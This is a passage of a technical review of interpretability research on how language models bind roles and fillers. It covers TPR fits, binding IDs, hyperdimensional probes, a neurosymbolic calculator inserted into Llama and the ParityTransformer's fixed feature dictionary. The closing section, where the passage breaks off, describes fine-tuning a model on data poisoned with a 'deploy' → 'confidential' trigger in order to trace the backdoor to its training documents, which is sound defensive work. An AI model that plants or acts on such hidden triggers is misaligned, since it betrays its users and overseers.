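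To rule it out, they left some pairs out of the fitting. For example, the fitting data never included C in third place, though it included C elsewhere and other letters in third place. If the network treats each pair as a separate item, those other cases don't help predict the missing vector. With *n* missing pairs, the best anyone could do is assign the *n* leftover letters to the *n* empty places at random, which is right once in *n*! attempts, or one time in six for three letters.

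The fitted formula did much better than this for nearly all the small networks and for the full stops of all seven language models. In GPT-OSS, it did so on five of the six tasks, all but arithmetic. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) ran a similar test on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When a sequence contained at least one pair missing from the fit, the network still gave the right output 94% of the time on average, ranging from 82% for one of the copying networks to 100% for the simplest design.

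This is the best evidence that the states have separate parts for the role and the filler. However, it covers only pairs in the network's training data, because the researchers withheld them only from the formula. A network can have a regular code for familiar combinations and still fail on new ones. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object.

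### Moving an adjective

Because the formula is a sum, a researcher can replace one role-filler pair by subtracting its vector from the network's actual state and adding the vector for another pair. For example, when GPT-OSS processes "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", subtracting the vector for "clever" as subject adjective and adding the vector for "clever" as object adjective should make it respond as it would to "The doctor helped the clever lawyer".

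McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, with an average success rate of 0.903. Some edits changed a filler. Replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Others changed a role:

| Edit to GPT-OSS's states | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one list to another in Python code | 0.950 |
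| Move an adjective between object and subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause | 0.958 |

A further test checked whether these edits only shifted words along the sentence. Edits that followed the sentence's grammatical structure worked well, but edits that followed only its word order mostly failed.

To move a word, an editor must change the states of many tokens, because later tokens also store it. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the tokens directly concerned, replacing a filler, such as an adjective, still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. So a word's identity seems to be stored mainly at its own token, while its place in the structure is spread over others.

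### One formula behind several research tools

If states are TPRs, it should be possible to derive the usual interpretability tools from the TPR formula. Zhang and McCoy derived four of them and compared each with its standard version. They fitted the formula to small recurrent networks and to six larger models. The larger models processed sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", in which only the subject, verb and object varied, drawn from 77 nouns and five verbs.

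Researchers have long known that subtracting and adding states can complete an analogy, as in king − man + woman ≈ queen. The formula predicts this because subtraction cancels every role-filler pair that two inputs share, leaving the difference between the two fillers, bound to the same role. For number sequences, adding such a difference identified the correct sequence 99.2% of the time.

Zhang and McCoy built a linear probe for the subject by approximately reversing *W*, unbinding the subject role and comparing the result with the 77 noun vectors. In the language model Qwen3-8B, this probe identified the subject in 99.7% of sentences, against 99.9% for a probe trained in the usual way. In the embedding model ModernBERT, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, 2026) studied a model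 trained on the board game Othello and similarly recovered 192 separate linear probes from one probe with a TPR structure.

*Sparse autoencoders (SAEs).* The derived SAE has 159 entries, one for each noun as subject, each noun as object and each verb. Across the six models, it accounted for 96% of the variance on average, slightly less than trained SAEs. Entries such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a filler, an internal structure that an ordinary dictionary doesn't show.

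Activation patching overwrites a model's state with its value from a different input. Instead of running the model on the second input, Zhang and McCoy calculated that value by swapping the subject's vector in a state they already had. In three language models, the effects had a correlation above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching across all layers and tokens.

The fit varied much more than these results suggest. In the small networks, the formula's output led to the right answer 99.97% of the time. The formula accounted for 94% of the variance on average, but for only 83% in one network that always answered correctly, so a formula can miss part of a state without affecting the task. It accounted for 90–94% of the variance for the three embedding models, but among the language models it accounted for only 64% for OLMo 2, 71% for Qwen3-8B and 74% for GPT-OSS.

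In the language models, a complete list of a sentence's words and roles leaves a quarter to a third of the variance in the full stop's state unexplained, which is a lot for such simple sentences. The formula had enough dimensions to give every word in every role its own vector, so what it missed must mostly depend on how particular words combine. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit may be looser because training never optimised the full stop's state to represent a sentence. The derived SAE explains 98% of the variance in OLMo 2, but only because it can give each of its 159 entries any strength instead of marking three of them as present.

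The small networks also show that a formula can stand in for a network's state even when linear probes can't reliably read that state. For one recurrent network that reversed sequences, replacing the state with the formula's output preserved the correct answer 99.96% of the time, so the network's own decoder could recover the first number in the sequence. Yet the derived probe for that number was right only 57% of the time, and an ordinary trained probe only 59%.

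### Binding with matching tags

Language models also have a way to bind items without putting them in the same state. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about where Bob lives, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand. They report that the model adds one tag, which they call a binding ID, to the states for "Alice" and "France", and a different tag to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". When a question mentions Bob, the model searches for the country with the matching tag.

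They estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then used it to exchange tags in LLaMA-30B. Exchanging the countries' tags made the model connect Alice with Thailand, and its accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 0.99 to 0.00. Exchanging only the people's tags had the same effect. When both were exchanged, the tags matched again and accuracy rose to 0.97. Adding random vectors instead made almost no difference.

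The model binds here by plain addition, which designers reject because it loses the pairing. If the model added all four words and their tags into one vector, the result would be the same whether Alice lived in France or Thailand. Addition works in this case because each word has its own state. When a whole sentence has to be stored at a full stop, its words share one state, so the two findings are compatible.

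Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, and IDs from one task also worked in others. But they also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested binding in nine models on ten tasks. Retrieving items by their position in the text worked well near the beginning and end of a series but was unreliable in the middle. There the models also relied on two other signals, one from the word paired with the answer and one that points to the answer directly. Someone who could read only one of these three signals would sometimes predict the wrong pairing.

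### How binding could mislead a search for features

A tag such as Bob's has no meaning of its own; it only has to match Thailand's and differ from the others. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) warn in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that a search for meaningful directions may therefore overlook such tags. They call the information that such searches miss "dark matter".

The opposite problem is finding the same feature several times. Suppose that a layer adds information about the previous word to the current word's state, after multiplying it by a matrix *A* to keep the two apart:

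*z* = *x* + *A**y*

Here *x* holds the features of the current word and *y* those of the previous one. A feature with direction *v* also appears along *Av*, and an SAE would probably have a separate entry for each direction. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo features". In Zhang and McCoy's SAEs, for example, each of the 77 nouns has one entry as subject and another as object.

Echoes could also make edits fail. If *v* represents toxic language, a probe trained on the last word of each text might learn only *Av*, the echo from the word before. The probe could predict toxic output well, but subtracting *Av* would leave *v* in place, and *v* might have more influence on what the model writes next. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this may be one reason the best direction for predicting a behaviour often differs from the best one for changing it.

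Binding by outer product would be harder still for an SAE, because 1,000 features could form a million ordered pairs. "Inspiring architecture" may be too rare for an SAE to find, even if "inspiring" and "architecture" are each common enough. Anyone who found the matrix *A*, though, could shorten the dictionary by using it to match up the echoes. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural. The later TPR results make the premise more plausible, at least for structured tasks, but they don't show how often echoes cause edits to fail.

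### Looser comparisons with GPT-2 and attention

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, looked for bundling and binding in the weights of GPT-2 small. They found that the columns of its weight matrices are nearly at right angles, which binding with a matrix requires. This is weak evidence of binding, because the columns of a large random matrix are nearly at right angles too.

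Knittel and colleagues also tried to express each neuron's input weights as an unweighted sum of word vectors. One neuron's weights had a cosine of 0.69 with a sum of vectors for mostly male first names. In the first layer, more than 80% of neurons had a cosine of at least 0.5 with their sums. For the middle layers, they also allowed the sums to include output vectors from earlier layers, and 30–50% of neurons reached 0.3.

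These figures need to be compared with chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the sum of the 40 closest matches among 50,000 random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.6 with any given direction. Knittel and colleagues restricted their candidates more than this, so the cosine expected by chance would be lower, but we can't say how much lower without a test on random weights. Their intervention experiment is more convincing. They traced a chain of neurons that seemed to promote the word "to" after certain other words, and switching off one of those neurons made "to" less likely after "In relation" but not after "I was listening". They call their findings preliminary.

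*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) applies the comparison to attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. Each earlier token supplies two vectors, a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. Attention compares the query with every key and returns an average of the values, weighted toward those whose keys match best. Dhayalkar interprets the keys as roles, the values as fillers and the whole step as a soft form of unbinding, after which the residual stream bundles the results.

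The mathematics partly supports this reading. If the weights were plain dot products between the query **q** and the keys **k**ⱼ, the output would be

Σⱼ (**q** · **k**ⱼ) **v**ⱼ = (Σⱼ **v**ⱼ**k**ⱼᵀ) **q**

The sum in brackets on the right is a TPR of all the keys and values, and multiplying it by **q** unbinds it. Standard attention, however, first exaggerates the differences between the weights and makes them add up to one. It also keeps every key and value separate, so it works more like a lookup table than a vector that holds many pairs. Dhayalkar lists other ways attention differs from a TPR, such as keys that overlap and heads (parallel units of attention) that do several jobs. He presents the account as a conceptual synthesis, and it doesn't show that any particular model binds this way.

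### From chosen sentences to free text

In the TPR tests, the researchers knew what each input contained and which roles to look for. For each task they tested on GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues wrote a procedure that assigned every token its role, and they chose only tasks that a simple symbolic program could perform perfectly. Zhang and McCoy used a single sentence pattern. Ordinary text has no agreed list of roles, and it can include irony, unfinished sentences and ambiguous pronouns. A poor fit on such text might mean that the model doesn't bind roles to fillers, or only that the researcher chose the wrong roles.

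A good fit is ambiguous too. Roles that encode an item's position from both ends of a list can fit a network that encodes only its position from the left, so the fitted formula may include distinctions that the network doesn't make. McCoy and colleagues suggest simplifying a successful formula until it no longer fits, but they didn't try this. The method also can't show which designed code a network resembles, because a suitable *W* can turn a TPR into any of the major ones.

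McCoy and colleagues note that in 2020 Soulos and colleagues successfully used the fitting procedure to find the roles, for recurrent networks on an artificial task. For language models, McCoy and colleagues supplied the roles themselves, because they wanted to study how a model represents known content without also having to discover what the content is. Anyone interpreting a model's representations of free text would have to do both. Even with the roles supplied, each formula for GPT-OSS covered one task at one layer, and analyzing six tasks took a little over 3,000 hours of GPU time.

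## Translating a trained model's states into a designed code

When nobody knows which symbols and roles a language model uses, a researcher can choose them in advance and train a second network to express the model's states in those terms. This reverses the method of McCoy and colleagues, who fitted a formula that approximates the states. The second network takes a state and returns a VSA vector that anyone with the codebook can query, without changing the language model.

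### From the residual stream to 4,096 signs

In *Hyperdimensional Probe*, Marco Bronzini and colleagues built such translators for six language models, from GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to Llama 4 Scout (109 billion). They gave each model analogies with the last word missing, such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", where the answer is "peso". The word pairs came from two standard collections, with some simple arithmetic added, and included currencies, capitals, family relations and verb forms. They combined pairs of the same kind to make 114,099 analogies.

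The researchers first compress the model's residual stream at the last token, from the middle layer to the final one. For OLMo-2, that is 33 vectors of 5,120 numbers each. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the researchers group the vectors into five clusters, average each cluster and add the five averages to get a single vector of 5,120 numbers. This compression keeps the translator small, but nobody can tell afterwards which layer a concept came from.

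A network with 55–71 million weights then maps this vector to 4,096 signs. Its training target is the complete analogy in the multiply-add-permute code:

**y** = sign( **Denmark** ⊙ **krone** + **Mexico** ⊙ **peso** )

The codebook has a random vector for each of the 2,996 words in the corpus. The target includes "peso", which has not appeared in the language model's input for this text, so the translator has to infer it from the model's state.

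The last step is to query **y**. Multiplying it by **Mexico** should give a noisy copy of **peso**. The procedure tries several of the analogy's words as queries, alone and in combination, and keeps the query whose output best matches one of the analogy's words, including the missing answer. A match counts if its cosine is above 0.1. Unrelated vectors of this length typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so a match by chance is very unlikely.

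For Llama 3.1 8B, the translator got 94% of the signs right on new combinations of pairs. The baseline is 75%, not 50%, because the translator also got 75% right when the researchers fed it scrambled states. For those, it returned almost the same vector every time, with entries close to −1 throughout. We would expect it to score 75% this way if ties are rounded to −1. The two products disagree in half of the positions, and rounding those ties to −1 would make about three quarters of the target's entries −1.

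### Finding the missing word

For the main test, Bronzini and colleagues reworded the analogies as "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" and translated the state at the final "to". They compared the probe with two other methods. The logit method predicts the next token directly from the states of intermediate layers, skipping the remaining layers. The other method used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same compressed states and labelled each entry with the ten tokens it promotes most. The table shows how often each method found the missing word.

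| Model | Model's own first prediction | Logit method | SAE, 10 strongest entries | SAE, 100 strongest entries | VSA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 27% | 30% | 6% | 40% | 69% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 37% | 41% | 21% | 86% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 47% | 60% | 93% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 59% | 75% | 92% | 89% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 53% | 71% | 53% | 89% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 77% | 60% | 92% | 87% |

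The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the words it had to find and had only 2,996 words to choose from. The logit method had no training and covers the model's whole vocabulary. The SAEs were trained without labels. Their 100 strongest entries did about as well as the probe, but each entry has ten labels, which allows up to 1,000 guesses.

The methods also produce different kinds of output. For "king is to queen as son is to", OLMo-2's first prediction was a question mark, and "daughter" came 37th. The logit method found no word from the codebook. The SAE returned "man", "human", "girl", "boy" and "gender", while the probe returned "son" and "daughter". The probe's answer is the tidiest, but the SAE's includes "gender", which describes well how the words are related. The probe could not output this relation because its training targets contained only the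 four words of each analogy.

### Who supplied "peso"?

When the probe finds a word that the model fails to produce, Bronzini and colleagues conclude that the model's state contains the answer. This is plausible for Llama 4, because its first prediction was usually a blank space and the logit method, which needs no training, found the answer in 77% of cases. The conclusion is more doubtful for GPT-2. Its own predictions and the logit method were each right in at most 30% of cases, compared with 69% for the probe. Either GPT-2's states contain much more than its output layer can decode, or the translator had learned the pairs itself.

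The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it changed the wording but reused the word pairs from training. Training had paired "Mexico" with "peso" many times. If a state recorded only "Mexico" and "currency", the translator could add "peso" from its own weights.

Two controls address part of this worry. With scrambled states, the probe found the right word only 8% of the time, and queries with unrelated words succeeded 10% of the time. The probe therefore depends on the state, but a translator that detected "Mexico" and supplied "peso" itself would pass both controls. The researchers say they could not measure how well their precautions worked. A second translator could be trained on deliberately wrong pairs, such as "Mexico" with "krone". If it learned those equally well, success on the true pairs would be little evidence of what the model has learned.

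The probe's failures are just as hard to interpret. On average it found no concepts in 12% of analogies, but for the two models examined in detail, it found none in about 90% of the arithmetic ones. Bronzini and colleagues suggest that these "blank" states reflect the abstract reasoning the task requires, but one of their examples only involves doubling 98, which should be easy for models of this size. Only 6% of the corpus was arithmetic, so the translator may simply have learned numbers badly.

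### Questions and steering

Ordinary questions have no template to supply the roles, so the researchers dropped binding for them. For each question about a Wikipedia passage, they added up the vectors of its nouns, verbs and adjectives. "What was the name of the ship that Napoleon" becomes **name** + **ship** + **Napoleon**, which doesn't record who did what. The translation was also less accurate. For Llama 3.1, its cosine with the target was 0.53, compared with 0.89 for the analogies.

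They then compared Llama's state before and after it answered each of 10,000 questions. When asked what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from, Llama answered "water and heat" instead of "solar energy and water". The probe found "try", "produce" and "hydrogen" from the question before Llama answered, but of these it found only "produce" afterwards. Across all the questions, the concepts the probe found became 4.8% less similar to those in the question, and 8.0% less similar where the answer was wrong.

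The researchers suggest that Llama's errors may come from losing focus on the question. The evidence for this is thin, because answer quality correlated only weakly (0.2) with the share of question concepts remaining afterwards, and nobody tested whether restoring the lost concepts improved the answers. In GPT-2 the question concepts faded more than in Llama, but the loss was no greater for wrong answers than for the rest.

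Restoring a concept would require a translator that also works in reverse. In an appendix, Bronzini and colleagues describe a preliminary version for languages. One half turns the state for a German sentence into the codeword **German**, and the other turns the codeword back into a state. Every German sentence shares the same codeword, so the second half learns roughly what German states have in common. To switch languages, the researchers remove the old language's direction from the model's state and add the new one's.

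Across the 56 pairs of different languages, the edit produced the intended language 64% of the time on average, ranging from 20% to 96%. The edit can also change the subject. One French prompt about a place in Utah led to a Spanish sentence about a village on the Costa del Sol. The test also makes little use of the designed code, because it involves a single symbol with no binding and the edit is ordinary addition of a direction.

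### A calculator between two layers

Dhanraj and Eliasmith make fuller use of the code by translating a state into symbols, computing with them and writing the answer back. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is 932 times 152 mod 1000?", each preceded by two solved examples of the same kind. Just before layer 17 of 32, a linear encoder turns the last token's state into a holographic reduced representation (HRR) with 2,048 entries, in the same form as the vector for "What is 842 mod 910?" described earlier.

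Seven queries recover the six digits and the problem type. An ordinary Python function for that type calculates the answer, here 664, and the program encodes it as another HRR. A linear decoder turns this HRR into a vector as long as Llama's state, and the new state is the average of this vector and the original state. Llama's remaining layers then run as usual.

At first, the decoder learns only to reverse the encoder. That isn't enough, because the decoder then produces the kind of state that goes with a question, while the vector it receives contains an answer. Dhanraj and Eliasmith therefore train it further until Llama gives the right answer. The trained decoder shows that an answer can be inserted at layer 17, but not that Llama represents its own answers in this form.

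They compared the method with two common ways of improving a model. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step before answering, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights. The final results appear in Dhanraj (2025), in *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo:

| Problem type | Digit-code method | Llama alone | Chain of thought | LoRA |
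|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.7% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 51.5% |
| Multiplication | 95.6% | 1.1% | 25.3% | 4.5% |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.2% | 62.6% | 93.2% | 74.5% |
| Least common multiple | 87.3% | 2.5% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Square, then modulo | 58.9% | 7.0% | 32.7% | 5.5% |
| Bitwise AND | 91.2% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Bitwise XOR | 99.4% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
| Bitwise OR | 97.6% | 4.4% | 7.8% | 10.5% |
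| Addition (untrained) | 98.2% | 100.0% | 78.8% | 46.5% |
| Integer division (untrained) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 72.0% |

The published version of the study, *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025), reports 88.6% lower loss and 15.4 times as many problems solved as with chain of thought and LoRA. The second figure exaggerates the advantage because it averages the ratios for the separate problem types, so types on which the alternatives nearly always failed dominate it. On XOR, for example, the method solved 90 times as many problems as chain of thought. Averaged over the eight trained types, it solved 90% of problems, compared with 31% for chain of thought and 21% for LoRA, or about three and four times as many, respectively.

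Even that isn't evidence that Llama reasons better, because the Python functions do the arithmetic and always get it right given the right inputs. Neither chain of thought nor LoRA had a calculator. A fairer comparison would have Llama write the problem as a line of Python for a computer to run.

The scores measure how well the encoder reads the problem and how well the decoder delivers the answer. The encoder reads accurately. It never mistook one trained problem type for another, and it misread 0.5% of ones digits, 1.2% of tens digits and 0.6% of hundreds digits. If these errors are independent, all six digits are right about 96% of the time. But the method scored only 59% on squaring followed by modulo, so the correct answer was probably often available but failed to change Llama's output. Dhanraj suggests that changing the state at a single layer may not be enough to redirect a calculation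 with several steps.

The method leaves untrained problem types alone by using the similarity threshold described earlier (a dot product of 0.8). None of the test questions on history, ethics and five other non-mathematical topics reached the threshold. The scores for addition and integer division therefore show that the method does little harm to other abilities, but not that it can solve new kinds of problem. LoRA, by contrast, cut the addition score from 100% to 46.5%.

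The thesis repeats the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, a model one-eighth the size. Average accuracy over all ten problem types rose from 24.3% to 80.5%, and multiplication accuracy rose from 2% to 88%. Even a model this small evidently contains a readable copy of problems that it can't solve.

### What a linear encoder can prove

A linear encoder can only recombine what is already in the state. Dhanraj therefore argues from the encoder's success that Llama already stores the two numbers and the problem type in a fairly separable form. The same argument would be much weaker for the Hyperdimensional Probe, whose translator is a large nonlinear network.

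But the argument doesn't extend to the binding. With the roles fixed, the HRR for a problem is a weighted sum of 68 yes-or-no facts, such as "the first number has a 4 in the tens place". There are ten for each of six digits and one for each of eight problem types. The linear encoder with the lowest squared error is therefore the same as 68 separate linear probes, with each output multiplied by a fixed vector and the results added up. The designed code puts the probes' results into one convenient vector, but it adds no evidence that Llama binds "tens" to "4".

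Llama may not even represent the digits separately. It reads each three-digit number as a single token, and there are only 1,000 of these. A linear map from 4,096 dimensions could simply memorize the digits of each number in each of the two positions. One could test for this by leaving some numbers out of the encoder's training and checking whether it still got their digits right, much as McCoy and colleagues left out role-filler pairs.

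In a later version, *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2026) gave up the linear encoder for accuracy, replacing it with a small transformer that reads the states of all the tokens in the question instead of only the last. They compared the two encoders on questions with more varied wording, training each on only 1,000 examples. The linear encoder misread 0.59 digits per three-digit number, and the transformer 0.03. Overall accuracy was 93.1% with the transformer, 53.6% with the linear encoder and 30.7% for Llama alone. In tests with four- and six-digit numbers, the transformer also handled longer inputs much better.

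The new encoder works best at layer 2, before Llama has done much with the question. At that depth the representations of the number tokens are still close to the input, and the encoder can use its own attention layers to find them and interpret the question. It is therefore closer to a second model reading the question than to a tool for decoding what Llama has computed. This makes it more useful as a front end for a calculator, but we can learn less about Llama from its output.

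### Symbols nobody named

A translator has to learn which states a symbol belongs to, so adding the symbol to the codebook isn't enough. Bronzini and colleagues note that their probe can't extract a concept that was absent from its training data, however large the codebook is. An SAE would be better for someone who doesn't know what to look for, despite its untidy output, because it doesn't need a list of concepts beforehand.

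An empty readout can be misleading. When Llama received an integer division problem, the closest known problem type in the encoder's output was modulo, with a dot product of 0.57, and the threshold correctly rejected it. The readout therefore contained no recognised problem, even though Llama alone answers 95% of integer division questions correctly.

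## A language model with a fixed dictionary inside

A translator reads a language model after training, and the model might not compute with the symbols the translator reports. Mack and colleagues addressed this problem by building the dictionary into a model before training it. In each layer of their ParityTransformer, the feed-forward block (MLP) receives only a weighted sum of a few dictionary vectors. The rest of the model is an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer.

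They trained two sizes of model on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The small one has 203 million parameters, 12 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. The large one has 1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers and 2,048 dimensions.

### From an index to a vector

Learning the dictionary would take too much memory. The large model has 32,768 features per layer, each with a vector of 2,048 numbers. Storing these vectors for 24 layers, along with an equally large encoder like the one in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), would add 3.2 billion weights to a model of 1.3 billion. The ParityTransformer instead computes each vector from the feature's index. According to the large model's published card, *cayley-large-2L-mlp_in-20B*, the bottleneck learns only one bias per feature, about 0.9 million numbers in total.

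The formula treats the index as a string of 22 bits, and each of the 2,048 positions in the vector has its own fixed 22-bit mask. The sign at a position is +1 if the number of places where the index and that position's mask both have a 1 is even, and −1 if it is odd. Dividing by √2048 gives the vector a length of 1. The masks together take up less than six kilobytes.

In a miniature version with eight dimensions, the indices and masks have six bits. The table shows the masks and the vectors for three indices.

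| Position | Mask | Index 100000 | Index 000100 | Index 100100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000000 | + | + | + |
| 1 | 100100 | − | − | + |
| 2 | 010101 | + | − | − |
| 3 | 110011 | − | + | − |
| 4 | 001111 | + | − | − |
| 5 | 101010 | − | + | − |
| 6 | 011110 | + | − | − |
| 7 | 111001 | − | + | − |

At position 3, for example, the index 100100 and the mask 110011 both have a 1 in exactly one place, so the sign is negative. The first half of each mask is the position in binary, lowest digit first. The second half is that number's inverse in a finite field, here a system of eight numbers where division still works.

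The last column is the product of the two before it. Its index, 100100, is the exclusive-or (XOR) of their indices, so it has a 1 wherever exactly one of them does. The same relation holds for any two indices, because where both have a 1 that matches the mask, XOR removes both. This lowers the total number of matches by two, so the total stays even or odd as before. Taking the XOR of two indices therefore multiplies their vectors entry by entry, which is how the multiply-add-permute code binds vectors.

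Mack and colleagues present their dictionary as coding theory and cite no VSA research, so this comparison isn't theirs. But Raviv (2024) proposes the same kind of codebook for VSAs in *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing*. In a *linear code*, the XOR of any two codewords is also a codeword.

### How far two features can overlap

The XOR rule also makes it easier to limit the overlaps. The overlap between two sign vectors is the average of their elementwise product, and that product is another vector from the same formula. So Mack and colleagues only had to show that every vector the formula produces, apart from the one with no minus signs, has nearly equal numbers of +1s and −1s. A theorem from number theory, the Weil bound, implies that the two counts differ by at most 2√d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions. Dividing by d gives the largest possible overlap:

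2/√d + 1/d

This is about 0.045 for the large model and 0.063 for the small one. Many pairs don't overlap at all, because two vectors are exactly perpendicular if their indices differ in only one half. The first 2,048 features of the large model don't follow the formula. Each points along a single axis of the state and overlaps every sign vector by exactly 1/√d, or 0.022. The whole dictionary therefore consists of 16 sets of 2,048 perpendicular directions.

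Random sign vectors have about the same typical overlap, but their maximum overlap is higher. Among 32,768 random vectors of this length, we expect the most similar pair to overlap by about 0.13, which is three times the formula's limit.

The ParityTransformer only adds its feature vectors and never binds them. Binding them could give an ambiguous result, because the product of two features' vectors may be the vector of a third feature. Raviv avoids this ambiguity by assigning roles and fillers to separate parts of the code. The large model could do the same for its sign vectors, because it uses only 15 of the 22 index bits and the other seven could label 127 roles. One could then split a bound pair exactly by solving linear equations, without a resonator network's search.

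### Picking 48 features

Comparing the state with every dictionary vector at every layer would be slow, so the bottleneck searches in two stages. It first scores the 2,048 features that lie along single axes and keeps the top 16. For each of these "parents", it then scores 256 candidates from the rest of the dictionary, at most 4,096 in all, and keeps the best 32 overall. The bottleneck adds up the 48 chosen vectors, weighted by their scores, and scales the sum to the length of the original state. The MLP receives only this scaled sum.

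Mack and colleagues also trained versions with a third stage, which in the small model keeps 64 more features, for a total of 112 out of 131,072. According to the card for that version, *cayley-small-3L-mlp_in-20B*, none of the features the search can reach was permanently inactive, whereas many entries in large SAEs are.

There is no need to decode the sum to find out which features are in it, because the model already lists them. The limit on overlaps also would not guarantee a correct decoding. Raviv cites a result that dot products always identify the *s* items in a sum if no two codewords overlap by more than 1/(2*s*). An overlap of 0.045 satisfies this for up to 11 items of equal strength, but the ParityTransformer uses 48. Typical combinations would have much less interference than this worst case.

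### Scores on the standard SAE tests

Mack and colleagues used the standard test suite SAEBench to compare the large model's features with those of two SAEs. One was a TopK SAE and the other a Matryoshka SAE, which has smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. They trained both SAEs on a *dense* model, an ordinary transformer of the same size without the bottleneck.

| Test at layer 12 | ParityTransformer | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
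|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| Automated interpretation (higher is better) | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.807 | 0.180 |

Sparse probing tests whether one or a few features are enough to detect a property of a text, such as its language. The ParityTransformer's lead on this test is small enough that it could be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the tests on a single SAE with different random seeds to see how much the scores varied. A difference had to be at least 0.012 to be reliable for probes that used five features, and at least 0.035 for probes that used one. The ParityTransformer leads by 0.016 with five features, which would be enough, and by 0.033 with one, which would be too little.

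Automated interpretation tests how well a language model's labels predict where features are active. The ParityTransformer scored at least 0.063 lower than the SAEs on this test, a gap well above the 0.016 that Chanin found necessary. So its features seem harder to label, at least by this method.

The largest difference is in absorption, where a specific feature such as "Golden Gate Bridge" replaces a general one such as "bridge". *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls these the "child" and "parent" features. The fixed dictionary rules out one cause, a learned vector midway between two features' directions, because no two vectors in the large ParityTransformer overlap by more than 0.045. The model could still learn to use one index for "Golden Gate Bridge" and leave the "bridge" index inactive. The low score suggests that this rarely happens in the cases tested, though Chanin did not audit this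 test.

On two editing tests, SCR and TPP, the ParityTransformer scored 0.060 and 0.001, while the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.398 and 0.275. The Matryoshka SAE's higher scores fit the strong results for that design in Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, but we can't conclude much from this comparison. SAEBench advises against both tests for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and Chanin advises against them altogether, partly because scores at some settings fell as an SAE's training went on.

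All these comparisons are also between two different language models. The dense model needed only 3 billion training tokens to predict text about as well as the ParityTransformer did after 20 billion, so some differences between their features may come from the ParityTransformer's extra training text.

### Changing answers and steering text

If the listed features are the ones a model uses, changing a few of them should change its answer. Mack and colleagues tested this on three tasks for which earlier researchers had identified the *circuit*, the parts of a model that produce the answer. In the first, the model must finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the second, it chooses "he" or "she" after an occupation. In the third, it completes the year a war ended, which must be later than the year the war began.

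For each test, the researchers took two prompts with different answers. They changed the first prompt's features one at a time, each time making the change that brought its state closest to the second prompt's. Then they checked whether the model now preferred the second answer. After one, two or four changes, the ParityTransformer switched to the second answer more often than the dense model, where they edited the features of four types of SAE. The advantage was smallest on the names task, which depends mostly on attention, the part of the model without a bottleneck.

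The way the researchers counted changes favours the ParityTransformer. A single change there can replace one feature with another, but in an SAE this takes two, one to remove the old feature and one to add the new one. It would be fairer to compare two changes in the ParityTransformer with four in an SAE. The results for the years are also imprecise, because only 17 to 23 pairs per run were usable. And since the researchers inserted the edited state into the residual stream after the layer, a successful edit doesn't show that the MLP used the features.

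In a second experiment, they steered the models towards 100 topics, such as religion, space and war, by strengthening features that were more active in texts about the topic. A language model then rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how far it had shifted towards the topic and how fluent it was. The ParityTransformer's best topic score was about 0.23 and the dense model's was about 0.18. A topic score of 0.5 means "very subtle hints", so neither model's text shifted far on average. The ParityTransformer had a clearer advantage in fluency, which fell less than the dense model's as the steering became stronger.

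Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks discard the unnatural parts of a steered state, because they pass on only the strongest features. This may be right, but the researchers also steered the ParityTransformer a little at every layer and the dense model strongly at one layer, because each model did best that way.

### Finding poisoned documents

The third application was tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. Mack and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on text in which they had inserted "deploy" followed by "confidential" in 1,024 places. The model then produced "confidential" after "deploy" in all 128 test cases, but in only 5% of cases without the trigger.

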